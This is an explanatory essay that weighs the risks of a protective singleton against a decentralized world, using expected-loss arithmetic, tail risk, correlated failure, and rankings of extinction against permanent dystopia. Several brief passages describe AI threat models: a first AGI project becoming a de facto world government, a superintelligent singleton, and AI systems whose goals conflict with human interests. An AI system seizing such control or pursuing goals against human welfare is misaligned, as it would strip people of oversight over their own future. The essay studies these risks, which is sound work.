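# How Bad Failure Would Be under a Protective Singleton and in a Decentralized World

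## Protective singletons, decentralized worlds and what counts as failure

A protective singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. People set up this agency to prevent catastrophes, and it can defeat any challenge to itself. It could be a world government or a superintelligent machine, meaning an artificial mind far more capable than any human. A decentralized world, which is roughly what we have today, has several independent powers, none of which can control the rest.

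The choice between a protective singleton and a decentralized world depends on how likely each is to end in disaster and on how much humanity would lose if it did. An order that seldom fails could still be the worse choice if its failures are permanent. The worry that a singleton's failures would be permanent goes back to the paper that defined the term.

### The singleton and its forms

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, presumably because the colonies might one day challenge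 it.

Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine strong enough that nobody could thwart its plans. Such a machine might stay almost invisible, enforcing a few background conditions like security and otherwise leaving people alone. Bostrom's oddest case is a moral code, with no government, that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can check on each other well enough, joining benefits even those who think it is nonsense, so it may spread to everybody. If it is also detailed enough to produce coordinated action worldwide, it counts as a singleton.

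All these forms can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. Bostrom says explicitly that singletons can be good, bad or neutral. The word "protective" therefore describes only why people set one up, and the singleton may still turn out badly.

### Why anyone would want one

The best-known argument starts from a thought experiment in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which asks what would have happened if anybody could have made a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. In his optimistic version, many cities burn, and states suppress the bomb only with informants, constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions. It was luck that real bombs need fissile material that is hard to produce. His hypothesis is that some future technology will make the devastation of civilization extremely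 likely unless humanity first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. The general solution would be extremely effective policing and a global authority able to bind every state. A protective singleton could provide both, and could also end arms races, which no single participant can safely quit. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

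Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a handful of major powers can deal with most global problems by agreement, without so drastic a remedy. He points to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the pollution that was damaging the ozone layer. That success was fairly easy, since no state gave up its means of defence by signing. The record on nuclear weapons is poorer. Bostrom observes that both sides in the Cold War accepted that the danger was real, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

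A singleton might also arise without anyone choosing it for protection. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) considers what happens if the first project to build artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, quickly goes on to build superintelligence. The project might gain such a large lead that it becomes a de facto world government. The note describes its conclusions as weakly held, and the scenario depends on progress being fast and concentrated in one place.

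### The decentralized world

Many writers call a decentralized world "multipolar". Such a world is related to the semi-anarchic condition but not identical to it. If every state constantly watched its own citizens, that would remove one part of the condition, but the world would still be decentralized as long as no state could command the others.

Decentralization doesn't require any particular number of powers either. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay about futures with one ruling AI or many, distinguishes an "oligopoly" of a few competing systems from a world with an immense population of them, trading or fighting under something like natural selection. Analyzing an oligopoly calls for game theory, while analyzing an immense population calls for economics and evolutionary theory, and the two worlds may well fail in different ways.

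### Existential catastrophe, severity and lock-in

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reached a definition of this kind by sorting risks according to their scope and severity. Scope is how many people a disaster affects, from one person to nearly all future generations. Severity is how badly it affects them, from barely noticeable to "crushing". An existential catastrophe is at the top of both scales. This includes a world in which people survive under a stable global regime that permanently blocks further technological change.

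This definition emphasizes permanence because of an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, although most people think the reverse. The survivors of the first war (about 80 million people, at today's population) could begin again on a planet that should stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, while the second war would leave nobody to do so.

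A disaster can be enormous without being existential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives three conditions for a catastrophe to fall short of existential: humans survive, civilization keeps enough capacity or can restore it, and people keep or can recover meaningful control over their affairs. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* sets the threshold for "civilizational devastation" at the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts for more than a decade. Losing 15 percent of the population, now about 1.2 billion people, would be worse than any disaster on record, but humanity might still recover completely.

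The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. Greaves (2023) surveys candidate definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and asks, among other things, whether the concept should depend on how events actually turn out or on what one could expect at the time. The choice matters particularly for singletons. If a tyrant seizes control of the whole world and the regime has a one in ten chance of someday falling, the catastrophe has arguably already happened under a definition based on expectations, but nobody can yet tell whether it has under one based on outcomes.

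For comparing failures it helps to have a number. Severity, or loss, will mean the share of the value of a good long-term future that a failure destroys: 0 is no loss, 1 is the loss from extinction, and anything above 1 is worse than extinction. (This is broader than Bostrom's usage, since it takes in scope and duration as well.)

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as its rulers or their values, is very likely to persist for an extremely long time. The feature can be good or bad. A singleton need not lock in everything about itself. For example, a world republic could keep its supremacy for ten thousand years and change its policies at every election. Bostrom claimed in 2005 that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges before they emerge. Whether that is plausible is a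 separate and large dispute.

### All the eggs in one basket

States turn bad too, and often have, but Bostrom argues that when a singleton turns bad, the whole of civilization turns bad with it: "All the eggs are in one basket." This is worse partly because a bad world government has more victims than a bad national one. It is also worse because a singleton has no neighbours, and Bostrom lists five ways in which neighbours limit the damage when a state fails.

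When a country stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other countries may overtake it, which gives its rulers some reason to copy them. Somin cites Britain's lead in the nineteenth century, that of the United States in the twentieth and the later rise of the "Asian Tigers", the fast-growing economies of East Asia. Other countries may also invade, which is how Nazi Germany ended. They may take in people who leave, as the United States has done for millions of migrants, many of them fleeing oppressive or corrupt governments. Their technology may also reach the country. Japan restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, then opened up and in 1872 completed its first railway with the help of British engineers. Other countries may also serve as an example, and Somin credits the visible success of the West with an important role in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe.

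The five corrections are a real advantage of a divided world, but none of them is quick or gentle. The Allied armies stopped the Nazi regime only after it had murdered millions. The same channels also carry harm. Bostrom notes that European ships and weapons were a catastrophe for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, and that spies sped up the Soviet atomic bomb.

If a singleton goes bad, all five disappear. No rival can overtake or invade it, and there is no foreign society to learn from.

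### No exit

Emigration is the correction Somin cares about most. He calls it "foot voting" and thinks it is in some ways better than the ballot. A single vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, while a family's choice of where to live determines which government it gets. Nobody can emigrate from a world government, and in an earlier post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Somin wrote that if it became oppressive, people would "have no recourse other than violent rebellion". They might do better under a world democracy, which they could vote out, but he doubts it would reliably stay democratic.

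He illustrates the doubt with a democratic world government that has an illustrative 1 percent chance of succumbing to dictatorship in any given year. He says this adds up to a 37 percent chance over a century, but 37 percent is the chance that the democracy survives (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The chance that it falls is about 63 percent, so his mistake understates his case.

Somin also argues that fear of retaliation has helped to keep nuclear weapons unused since 1945. A world government with a monopoly on them would not have to fear retaliation, and a tyrannical one could destroy a rebellious city as a warning to the others. He puts the probability of global totalitarianism in the next century or two at "far less than 50 percent", even if a world government comes into being, but he thinks the stakes are high enough that a small risk should still give people pause.

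### Could a singleton keep its own neighbours?

Bostrom himself replied that a good singleton might deliberately keep an "internal ecology" of different societies under its protection. It need not be monolithic, and its inhabitants could set its goals through elected representatives.

This would work fairly well against some failures. If one province adopted a disastrous economic policy, its people could move to another, and its government could copy what had worked in neighboring provinces. Somin concedes that a world state might make migration easier by removing national barriers, though he notes that many governments tolerate barriers to movement within their borders.

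The reply is much weaker against a failure at the centre. No province can overthrow the central agency, because an agency that a province could overthrow would not be a singleton. The diversity also lasts only as long as the centre permits it. Somin adds that central power has tended to grow, especially in crises, even in federations with written constitutions such as the United States, Canada and Australia. The remedy is available under a good singleton, but the worrying case is a singleton that was good and has stopped being so. Bostrom returned to this problem in 2019, when he described global governance as creating a "single point of failure", because a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

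### The claim, premise by premise

The argument also assumes that disasters in a decentralized world tend to be partial. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that this holds for AI. With many systems of roughly equal power, one whose goals conflict with human interests need not be fatal. The others can contain it, provided that attack is not much easier than defence, and people can learn from the mistake and build the next one better. But the essay also warns that competition may favour systems that devote no resources to human welfare. That pressure would act on all of them at once, so the resulting failure would not be partial.

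Others hold that many-actor systems fail worse in general, because their members can race to the bottom, collude or deadlock. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) answers that this objection compares a well-designed single system with a poorly understood system of many actors. A single system that is subtly wrong has no redundancy and no outside check. The paper grants that decentralization alone guarantees nothing, which seems right and is why the third premise below includes the word "mostly".

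1. Failed singletons last. They have the power to defeat internal challenges, and no outside society exists to correct them.
2. What lasts can be worse than extinction. A permanent dystopia, a lasting world of little or negative value in which people or other sentient beings survive, could have a severity above 1.
3. The catastrophes of a decentralized world are mostly partial. They ruin some societies and spare others, or they leave survivors who can rebuild.
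4. Therefore a lower chance of failure does not settle the choice in favour of a protective singleton. It might fail less often than a decentralized world and still have the larger expected loss.

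## Multiplying the chance of failure by the size of the loss

The usual way to weigh how often something fails against how badly it fails is to calculate an expected loss. An analyst lists the kinds of failure possible under an order, multiplies the probability of each by its loss, and adds up the products:

Expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Each p is the probability of one kind of failure within a fixed period, such as a century, and each L is that failure's severity on the scale where the loss from extinction is 1. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan in much the same way, multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults by the share of the loan the bank would then lose (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2005, *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*).

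To compare two orders, it helps to group all the failures of each. Let P be the chance that an order fails at all, and let L be its average loss when it does, with likelier failures counting for more. The singleton (S) is a lesser risk than the decentralized world (D) if P_S × L_S is smaller than P_D × L_D. Rearranged, the condition is:

P_D / P_S > L_S / L_D

If a decentralized world is four times as likely to fail as a singleton, the singleton is the lesser risk only if its average failure is less than four times as bad as the decentralized world's. The two risks are equal at the break-even ratio, which is four in this example. The comparison covers a single period and ignores recurring hazards and people's attitudes to risk.

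### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a protective singleton has a 5 percent chance of failing and that every failure is a permanent dystopia worse than extinction, with a loss of 1.5. A decentralized world has a 20 percent chance of failing, but humanity recovers from nine in ten of those failures, each with a loss of 0.02. The tenth is unrecoverable and has a loss of 1.

| Failure | Chance | Loss | Chance × loss |
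|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton, permanent | 5% | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| Decentralized world, recoverable | 18% | 0.02 | 0.0036 |
| Decentralized world, unrecoverable | 2% | 1 | 0.02 |

The average failure in the decentralized world causes a loss of 0.118, and that world's expected loss is about 0.024. The singleton is a quarter as likely to fail, but its average failure is almost 13 times as bad, so its expected loss is about three times as large. The singleton would have a lower expected loss than the decentralized world only if its chance of failure were below about 1.6 percent.

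This result comes mostly from the permanence of the singleton's failures. The singleton has a 5 percent chance of ending in a permanent catastrophe, while the decentralized world has a 2 percent chance because most of its failures are recoverable. Even if the singleton's failures were no worse than extinction, its expected loss would be 0.05, and it would still be the greater risk.

Which world has the lower expected loss depends heavily on u, the fraction of the decentralized world's civilization-scale catastrophes from which no recovery follows. The average loss from a failure in that world is 0.02 × (1 − u) + u. Multiplying this by the 0.20 chance of failure and setting the result equal to the singleton's expected loss of 0.075 gives u ≈ 0.36. The singleton is therefore the lesser risk if more than about 36 percent of the decentralized world's failures are unrecoverable. If a failed singleton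 were only as bad as extinction, that threshold would fall to about 23 percent, so the claim that it is worse than extinction changes the result only when the unrecoverable share is between those two figures. The loss assigned to recoverable disasters has little effect, since lowering it from 0.02 to zero would still leave the decentralized world with an expected loss of 0.02.

### Four mistakes in setting up the comparison

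One mistake, made before any multiplying, is to compare the failure of one order with the success of the other. An opponent of world government might describe an everlasting tyranny in detail and then offer today's democracies as the alternative. This amounts to comparing 0.075 with zero, and readers can spot it because failures are listed for only one of the two orders. Supporters of a singleton can make the same mistake by comparing a nuclear war with a wise and gentle world government. In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz named the habit of judging real arrangements against ideal ones the "nirvana fallacy".

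Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, addressed a version of this problem in the debate over nuclear power. Critics of a large American study of reactor accidents said that no list of accidents could be complete, and concluded that nobody should build reactors. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the premise but replied that any alternative to reactors would also need a risk analysis, and its list would be incomplete too. They suggested adding an "other" category for everything nobody has thought of. Analysts could estimate its probability partly from how long similar systems had run without such a surprise. A decentralized world has thousands of years of such experience, though little of it with modern weapons. No singleton has ever existed, so the "other" category should probably get more weight for a singleton.

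A singleton can by definition defeat any challenge, but this does not show that any institution people could build would last forever if it failed. If an order that could fall, for example through a split among its rulers, is said never to have been a singleton, then singletons are permanent only by definition. The founders of a world authority can choose its laws and weapons, but they cannot simply choose to make it invincible. Bostrom, whose definition this is, says only that a singleton might last forever. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, casts doubt on whether any agency could prevent every threat to itself. It defines an "inevitable threat" as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it. If every possible agency faces such a threat, no singleton can be strictly permanent.

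The remedy is to treat permanence as one more uncertain input. If each reversible failure of the singleton in the example carried a loss of 0.02, as in the decentralized world, the singleton would become the lesser risk once people could undo more than about 70 percent of its failures. Someone who defines a singleton's failures as permanent will never check how many of them people could undo.

Analysts may also count one failure under both orders. Kaplan and Garrick require that no event appear in more than one category of scenario. This is harder to ensure with world orders than with burst pipes, because one order can turn into the other. A state in a decentralized world might gain a decisive technological lead, conquer everyone else and rule as a tyrant. The result would be a bad singleton, but it would have come about because the world was decentralized.

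A sensible rule is to count each failure against the choice that led to it. The conquest then counts against the decentralized world. Tyranny that later develops under a protective singleton counts against the singleton, as does a war that breaks out because some states try to impose a singleton by force, a danger Bostrom mentions. If half of the unrecoverable failures in the example, a 1 percent chance, are conquests with a loss of 1.5, the decentralized world's expected loss rises from about 0.024 to about 0.029. An analyst who also added this 1 percent to the singleton's chance of failure would put the singleton's expected loss at 0.09 instead of 0.075. A failure that appears in both lists has probably been counted twice. It would be just as wrong to count the conquest only against the singleton, since preventing such conquests is one reason to want a protective singleton.

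An average can also hide a small chance of an enormous loss. In the example, the average failure of the decentralized world causes a loss of 0.118, but each failure causes a loss of either 0.02 or 1. About 85 percent of the expected loss comes from the 2 percent chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe. If an analyst ignored this chance as negligible, the expected loss would drop from 0.024 to less than 0.004. Estimating severity from history has the same effect, because humanity has survived every disaster on record, and nobody would be making estimates if it had not. A single figure for severity, with no description of the worst cases, is a sign of this problem.

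The problem is worst when a distribution is "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme events are rare but not astronomically rare. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) points out that it may be impossible to estimate the mean of such a distribution reliably from a finite sample, because a single extreme event, or the lack of one, can change the estimate completely.

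### Means and tails

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, because the product can be the same for a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance. They prefer "probability and consequence", and define a risk as the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage. One can plot this list as a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. The expected loss is only the mean of that curve.

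In the worked example, the chance of losing at least 0.02 is 5 percent under the singleton and 20 percent in the decentralized world, while the chance of losing at least 1 is 5 percent and 2 percent, respectively. The two curves cross, so neither risk is greater at every level of damage. Reducing each curve to one number lets us rank them, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that this loses a great deal of information. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, similarly calls the expected value a "simple but insufficient" definition of risk. She thinks it is useful to people who care about average losses, but not enough for those who give extra weight to the extremes.

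Insurers and banks therefore also measure the tail. One measure, value-at-risk, is the loss they will exceed with only some small probability, such as 1 percent. Another is the tail average, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases. The choice between them matters when the disaster is very rare. *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits* (Busse, Dacorogna and Kratz, 2013) models an insurer with 10,000 policies and adds a 0.1 percent chance of a crisis that makes losses much more likely on every policy at once. The expected loss per policy rises only from 10.00 to 10.02. The insurer also charges each policy for the capital it holds against bad outcomes. This charge hardly changes when it is based on value-at-risk, because the chance of a crisis is well below the 1 percent threshold. When it is based on the tail average, it rises almost ninefold, from 0.037 to 0.323.

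### Independent and correlated failures

The crisis does so much damage to the insurer because it hits all the policies at once. In a large portfolio of independent risks, good luck in one place tends to offset bad luck in another, but nothing offsets a risk that affects everything. The same holds for societies. If ten regions each have a 10 percent chance of collapsing in a given century, and the collapses are independent, one region collapses on average and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If all ten instead depend on a single system that has a 10 percent chance of collapsing and taking every region down with it, the average is still one region, but the chance of losing all ten is one in ten.

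| | Ten independent regions | One pooled system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of regions lost | 1 | 1 |
| Average in the worst 1% of cases | about 4.2 | 10 |
| Chance of losing all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

If each lost region added the same amount of harm, the expected loss would be the same with or without pooling. But losing all ten regions is probably far more than ten times as bad as losing one, since no region would be left to help the others rebuild. If so, pooling raises the expected loss as well as making extreme losses more likely.

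A protective singleton is supposed to do better than this by making collapse less likely. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam imagine 100 ladders, each with a one in ten chance of falling. If the ladders are independent, the chance that they all fall is negligible. Tying them together makes each one much less likely to fall but creates a real chance that they all fall at once. Similarly, if the pooled system had only a 2 percent chance of collapsing, the average number of lost regions would drop from 1 to 0.2, but the chance of losing all ten would be 2 percent. The singleton would look better by most everyday measures, perhaps for centuries.

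Pooling helps when shocks are small, because the parts of a system can share them. *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk* (Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez, 2013) studied how financial networks resist shocks and found a sharp transition from a safe regime to a risky one. Diversification became harmful once only about 2 percent of the shocks came from a fat-tailed distribution. That figure can't be carried over from banks to civilizations, but it suggests that a few extreme shocks can outweigh many ordinary ones.

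Failures in a decentralized world are not necessarily independent. Paté-Cornell warns that assuming independence can greatly understate the chance of failure, because an outside event such as an earthquake strikes every part of a building at once. Separate actors can also become exposed to the same risks by making similar choices. Nicholas Beale, David Rand and Martin Nowak studied this problem among banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). A bank that spreads its investments lowers its own chance of failing, but if many banks spread theirs in the same way, they may all fail together.

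Artificial intelligence could have a similar effect. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve System economists, analyses many AI agents built on one underlying model. A fault in that model hits all of them at once, so adding agents never brings the tail average below a certain floor. If two hundred sovereign states all ran their armies and power grids on the same model, the world would still be decentralized, but it would be as exposed to a fault in that model as a singleton would be.

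## Ranking extinction, permanent dystopia and stagnation

The loss of 1.5 for a permanent dystopia in the worked example was only an illustration. Two people could agree about every fact of life in a dystopia and still disagree about whether its loss is 0.9 or 100, because they have different views of what makes a future good.

To place an outcome on the scale, one has to value three things: a good long-term future, extinction and the outcome itself.

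Loss = (value of good future − value of outcome) / (value of good future − value of extinction)

If extinction has a value of zero, an outcome's loss is 1 minus the ratio of its value to a good future's value. A world with 5 percent of a good future's value has a loss of 0.95, and a world whose value is the negative of a good future's has a loss of 2. The formula divides by zero if a good future has the same value as extinction, and some moral views come close to saying it does.

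*Democratising Risk*, a paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, objects that defining existential risk by lost future value builds in utilitarian and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. The formula can work with other assumptions, but whoever uses it has to state them.

### Bostrom's classes and Ord's dystopias

Bostrom's paper on existential risk prevention sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. It defines them in terms of "technological maturity", the point at which humanity's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

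- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilization collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and rebuilding.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them permanently.

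A failed singleton could belong to any of the last three classes. A world government that banned new technology forever would cause permanent stagnation, a tyranny with mature technology would be a flawed realization, and a good singleton that went bad after technological maturity would be a subsequent ruination. The classes are based on how humanity misses a good future and indicate little about how people live afterwards. For example, permanent stagnation includes both a comfortable society that stops inventing things and a few starving bands who never rebuild.

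In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe by what is left afterward: extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization is intact but has "little or no value". He further divides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them, as the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Dystopia* explains.

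In an *enforced* dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. People usually fear this kind from a singleton, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* classes a lasting global totalitarian regime as one. An *undesired* dystopia is one that nobody wants. The entry's example comes from the blogger Scott Alexander: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. A decentralized world could fall into this kind of trap without any ruler.

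A *desired* dystopia is one that most people want. Bostrom's example is an advanced society whose members have handed everything over to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious. It might look splendid from outside, but according to many moral theories, nobody would benefit from it.

These categories don't determine how bad an outcome is either. According to the entry, a classical utilitarian might consider it a dystopia if everybody lived forever as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, because so much more would have been possible. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might not consider a world without consciousness a catastrophe.

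### Maxipok

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome". An OK outcome is one that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule treats extinction and permanent dystopia alike, because neither is OK, and it doesn't distinguish between OK outcomes.

Maxipok can favour the order with the higher expected loss because it ignores differences in severity between existential catastrophes. Under maxipok, every existential catastrophe has a loss of 1 and everything else a loss of 0, so the better order is the one less likely to end in existential catastrophe. Suppose a singleton has a 1 percent chance of producing a world whose actual loss is 10, while a decentralized world has a 2 percent chance of extinction, with a loss of 1. Maxipok favours the singleton, although its expected loss is 0.10 and the decentralized world's is 0.02.

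Maxipok can also go wrong because it ignores differences in value among outcomes that are OK. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a scenario in which terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilization 5 percent less valuable at all future times.

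The paper separates the two effects of any action:

Change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 stands for doing nothing and 1 for taking the action. With K₀ set at 1, the world government adds 0.01 in expected value by lowering extinction risk but subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse, a net loss of 0.04. It would still be the right choice under maxipok. The government would be worth having only if it reduced extinction risk by more than 5 percentage points.

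The world government in this example succeeds in stopping every attack. The 5 percent loss that comes with this success is certain, while the catastrophe the government prevents is unlikely. The percentages are invented, but they show that a small permanent loss can outweigh a large reduction in risk.

### Whether futures are all or nothing

Maxipok would still be a good guide if such intermediate futures hardly ever occurred. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this premise "Dichotomy": possible futures fall almost entirely into two clusters, one with very high value and one with little or none, and nothing we do can move them outside these clusters. The paper considers three arguments for the premise and rejects them all.

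One argument is that any civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1 percent of the possible value will eventually reach 90 percent. People might work out what is morally best and, once they have satisfied their selfish wants, spend the rest of their wealth on doing good. The paper replies that they might spend it on something else, such as endless temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. This reply is especially strong for a singleton, because no competitor could force its ruler to change course.

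Another argument is that value has a ceiling, and that most futures in which humanity survives come close to it. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people. Few of us would accept a 99.9 percent risk of painless extinction for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better. But a ceiling on goodness doesn't imply a floor under badness. The paper asks the reader to imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system sustain a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Ten times as many such beings would seem to be about ten times as bad. If so, it would be worth gambling on a technology that either ended this world painlessly or made it ten times as large only if the chance of a painless end were above 90 percent. (The paper says below 10 percent, apparently because it swapped the two probabilities.)

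If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, bad futures don't really cluster together, since some are near zero in value and others are far below it. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so if a utopia in one solar system is near the ceiling on value, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as that utopia is good. Even a minuscule chance of that future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. The paper presents this as a difficulty for anyone who defends maxipok by appealing to a ceiling on value.

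The remaining argument is that the best use of resources produces over a thousand times as much value as nearly any other likely use, so a future that misses it is close to worthless. There is some evidence for this from a survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. The paper takes no side, but adds that different groups might divide the universe between them. If a tenth of it went to people who used it in the best way, the future would have at least a tenth of the best possible value.

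A divided world is likely to contain societies with different values, so its good and bad uses of resources would average out. A singleton could also divide its territory among such societies, but if it imposed one set of values everywhere, its future would be closer to all or nothing. Dichotomy is therefore a more plausible premise for a singleton than for a divided world.

### What defenders of maxipok can say

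Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. Every rule of thumb sometimes gives bad advice, so a case where maxipok does so doesn't refute it. It should be judged by whether people would do better with another rule. Rival governments can also agree more easily on "prevent existential catastrophe" than on "lock in good values", since they disagree about which values are good.

Defenders of maxipok can also rely on a weaker premise, that most of the possible lock-ins that would take us away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value. Those lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes, and avoiding them would already be part of maxipok. Another reply is that if space ends up divided among thousands of groups, their differences will average out. Most futures in which humanity survives would then be about equally good, and surviving until the division would matter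 most.

These are good replies when the choice is whether to fund asteroid detection or pandemic prevention. They are less helpful in choosing between a singleton and a decentralized world, where one option might permanently change how good the future is if humanity survives. They also don't address futures worse than extinction, which maxipok treats as no worse than extinction.

### Oppression and extreme suffering

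The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) wrote in *The Totalitarian Threat* that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". He quoted the speech in Orwell's novel describing a world of fear and torment in which progress means "progress towards more pain". Caplan noted that it is tempting to play down totalitarianism because it would probably not wipe out humanity. Even in Cambodia, where the totalitarian death rate was highest, 75 percent of the population was still alive after three years of Khmer Rouge rule.

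Caplan offers this as a possibility and doesn't argue for it at length. A speech by a fictional torturer is weak evidence of what an everlasting regime would be like, and some of Caplan's own history is evidence against it. He says twentieth-century totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to try to change human nature. After Stalin's death, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. He also suggests drugs or genetic engineering might one day create a population that wanted to obey, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The technologies that made a regime permanent could therefore make it less violent. Whether they would also make it less bad depends on how much freedom matters apart from happiness.

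An oppressive world is also different from a world of extreme suffering. Even under a harsh dictatorship, people eat, fall in love and tell jokes, and it may be hard to say whether their lives are worth living. Lives in the imagined solar system full of pain are clearly not worth living. The victims of such suffering need not be human or politically oppressed. A free society that did not care about animals or digital minds could cause suffering on that scale, and the *Dystopia* entry describes the lives of some animals bred for food as already having aspects of a dystopia.

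A world in which most lives are worse than nothing could last even if people would not choose to go on living in it. A regime with total control could take that choice away, and animals and digital minds might never have it.

### Adding up happiness and suffering

On classical totalling views, a world's value is its total happiness minus its total suffering, no matter who experiences them or when. Suppose five worlds are equally large and last equally long. The numbers are invented, with the happiness of the good future set at 1.

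| World | Happiness | Suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Good future | 1 | 0 |
| Comfortable stagnation | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Harsh totalitarianism | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mass suffering | 0 | 1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |

Comfortable stagnation has a value of 0.7 and a loss of 0.3. Mass suffering has a loss of 2. Harsh totalitarianism has the same loss as extinction, but only because its happiness and suffering balance. Its loss would be 0.9 if happiness were 0.5, and 1.1 if happiness were 0.3. People with the same moral assumptions can therefore disagree about whether tyranny is worse than extinction if they disagree about what daily life under tyranny would be like.

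A loss much above 2 would require suffering to be more intense than happiness can be, or to affect more beings. In humans, terrible pain is easier to produce than great joy. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that this is because we evolved, and an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, but nothing can improve them as much in so short a time. Minds with a different origin might be capable of joy as intense as their pain.

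Size matters even more than intensity. Bostrom's conservative estimate is that humanity could have at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length, over a million times the number of people now alive. If the good future also spread to 10²² star systems, anything confined to Earth would have almost no value or disvalue by comparison. Comfortable stagnation and tyranny on Earth would then both have a loss of almost exactly 1, whether or not the tyranny's subjects had lives worth living. A dystopia would be clearly worse than extinction only if it also spread through space. Many people will find it hard to believe that a happy, free but earthbound humanity would be practically as great a loss as no humanity at all, which is a reason to doubt either the method or the choice of so vast a future as the standard.

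### Giving suffering more weight

Suffering-focused views hold that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. A simple version counts each unit of suffering ten times. Harsh totalitarianism then has a value of 0.4 − 4 = −3.6 and a loss of 4.6, while mass suffering has a loss of 11. Even comfortable stagnation is slightly worse than extinction, with a loss of 1.2, because it still contains a little suffering.

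In the worked example, where the loss from a failed singleton is 1.5, the singleton is the lesser risk only if its chance of failure is below 1.6 percent. If the loss were 4.6, that chance would have to be below about 0.5 percent.

These figures depend on the good future having almost no suffering. If it had a tenth as much suffering as happiness, its value would be 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0. Extinction would then be no loss, and the scale would have no unit. With more suffering than that, extinction would be an improvement. Most people take this as evidence against the heavier weighting, although its defenders can avoid the conclusion by giving independent value to other things, such as people's wish to go on living. The intuition behind the weighting is still hard to dismiss, since few of us would accept an hour of the worst torture for an hour of the greatest bliss.

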